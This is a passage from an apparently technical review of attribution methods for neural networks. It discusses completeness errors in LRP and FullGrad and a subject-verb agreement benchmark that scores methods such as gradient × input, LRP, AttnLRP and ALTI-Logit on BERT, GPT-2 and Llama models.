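The two methods with the smallest completeness errors have the lowest deletion scores. The LRP methods assign some relevance to biases, so a nonzero error is normal for them, but an average error of 216 is far more than one would expect from a method designed to conserve the logit. The method with that error still ranked patches better than gradient × input did.

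FullGrad+, the most successful map in the study, isn't complete either. It adds together the gradient × activation maps from every layer. In a 12-layer network without biases, each of these maps would sum to the logit under LibraGrad's rules, so the combined map would sum to 12 times the logit. The completeness error of zero is for FullGrad, which counts the input only once. Leaving out the stored biases would also make FullGrad incomplete, but in the ablation it lowered FullGrad+'s score by only 0.2 points.

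These results support a narrower argument for completeness than Mehri and colleagues make. A large error can be a sign that a backward rule doubles some contributions and cancels others, which also distorts their order. Correcting the rule can then improve the ranking, but forcing the total to match without correcting the rule would not.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Removal tests can't compare attributions with a known correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Arras and colleagues instead chose a language task in which grammar suggests which word should matter. In "The letters in the drawer are", the plural subject "letters" determines the form of the verb. They computed attributions for the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other form, and checked whether the largest fell on the subject. Any contribution that raises both logits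 equally cancels in this difference.

Their benchmark contains about 29,000 examples from real text, with subjects identified by software that analyses grammar. They tested two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and scored only the examples that the model got right. The table gives the share of examples in which the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 1B | Llama 3B |
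|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |

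Gradient × input did slightly worse than chance on GPT-2 small and never found the subject in more than 38% of the examples. LRP, which freezes the activation gates, attention weights and normalisation denominators, found it in 56% to 82%. Because LRP freezes all three together, the comparison doesn't show the effect of freezing the activation gates alone.

AttnLRP also assigns relevance to the scores used to compute the attention weights. This helped on BERT and Llama but not on GPT-2. The best method on GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, which traces the contributions of attention layers back to the tokens but stops at the outputs of feedforward layers. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the ranking differs between model families with such similar components, so a good result on one family is weak evidence about another.

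Most of their other measures give similar results within each family. On Llama 1B, for example, 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, compared with 18% for gradient × input and 13% for random attributions. The exception was a measure that requires a positive share for every subject token and a zero or negative share for all others. Gradient × input scored highest on this measure, between 0.497 and 0.608, but random attributions scored about 0.5. (Arras and colleagues credit this result to the plain gradient in their text, but in their table it scores no more than 0.153.) They conclude that the measure rests on a bad assumption, since other words can also support the correct verb form.

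A mistake in the answer key can affect scores as much as the choice of method. An earlier version of this task, by other researchers, treated the first subject in a sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to a different clause. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks, which equal 1 if a method always ranks the correct subject first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with the earlier key. With the corrected key, it scored 0.81 and LRP scored 0.71.

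Even a correct answer key describes the sentence's grammar, not the model's calculation. In "The letters in the drawers are", a model could choose "are" because "drawers" is plural. An attribution that correctly identified this shortcut would count as a failure, because the key names "letters", the grammatical subject.
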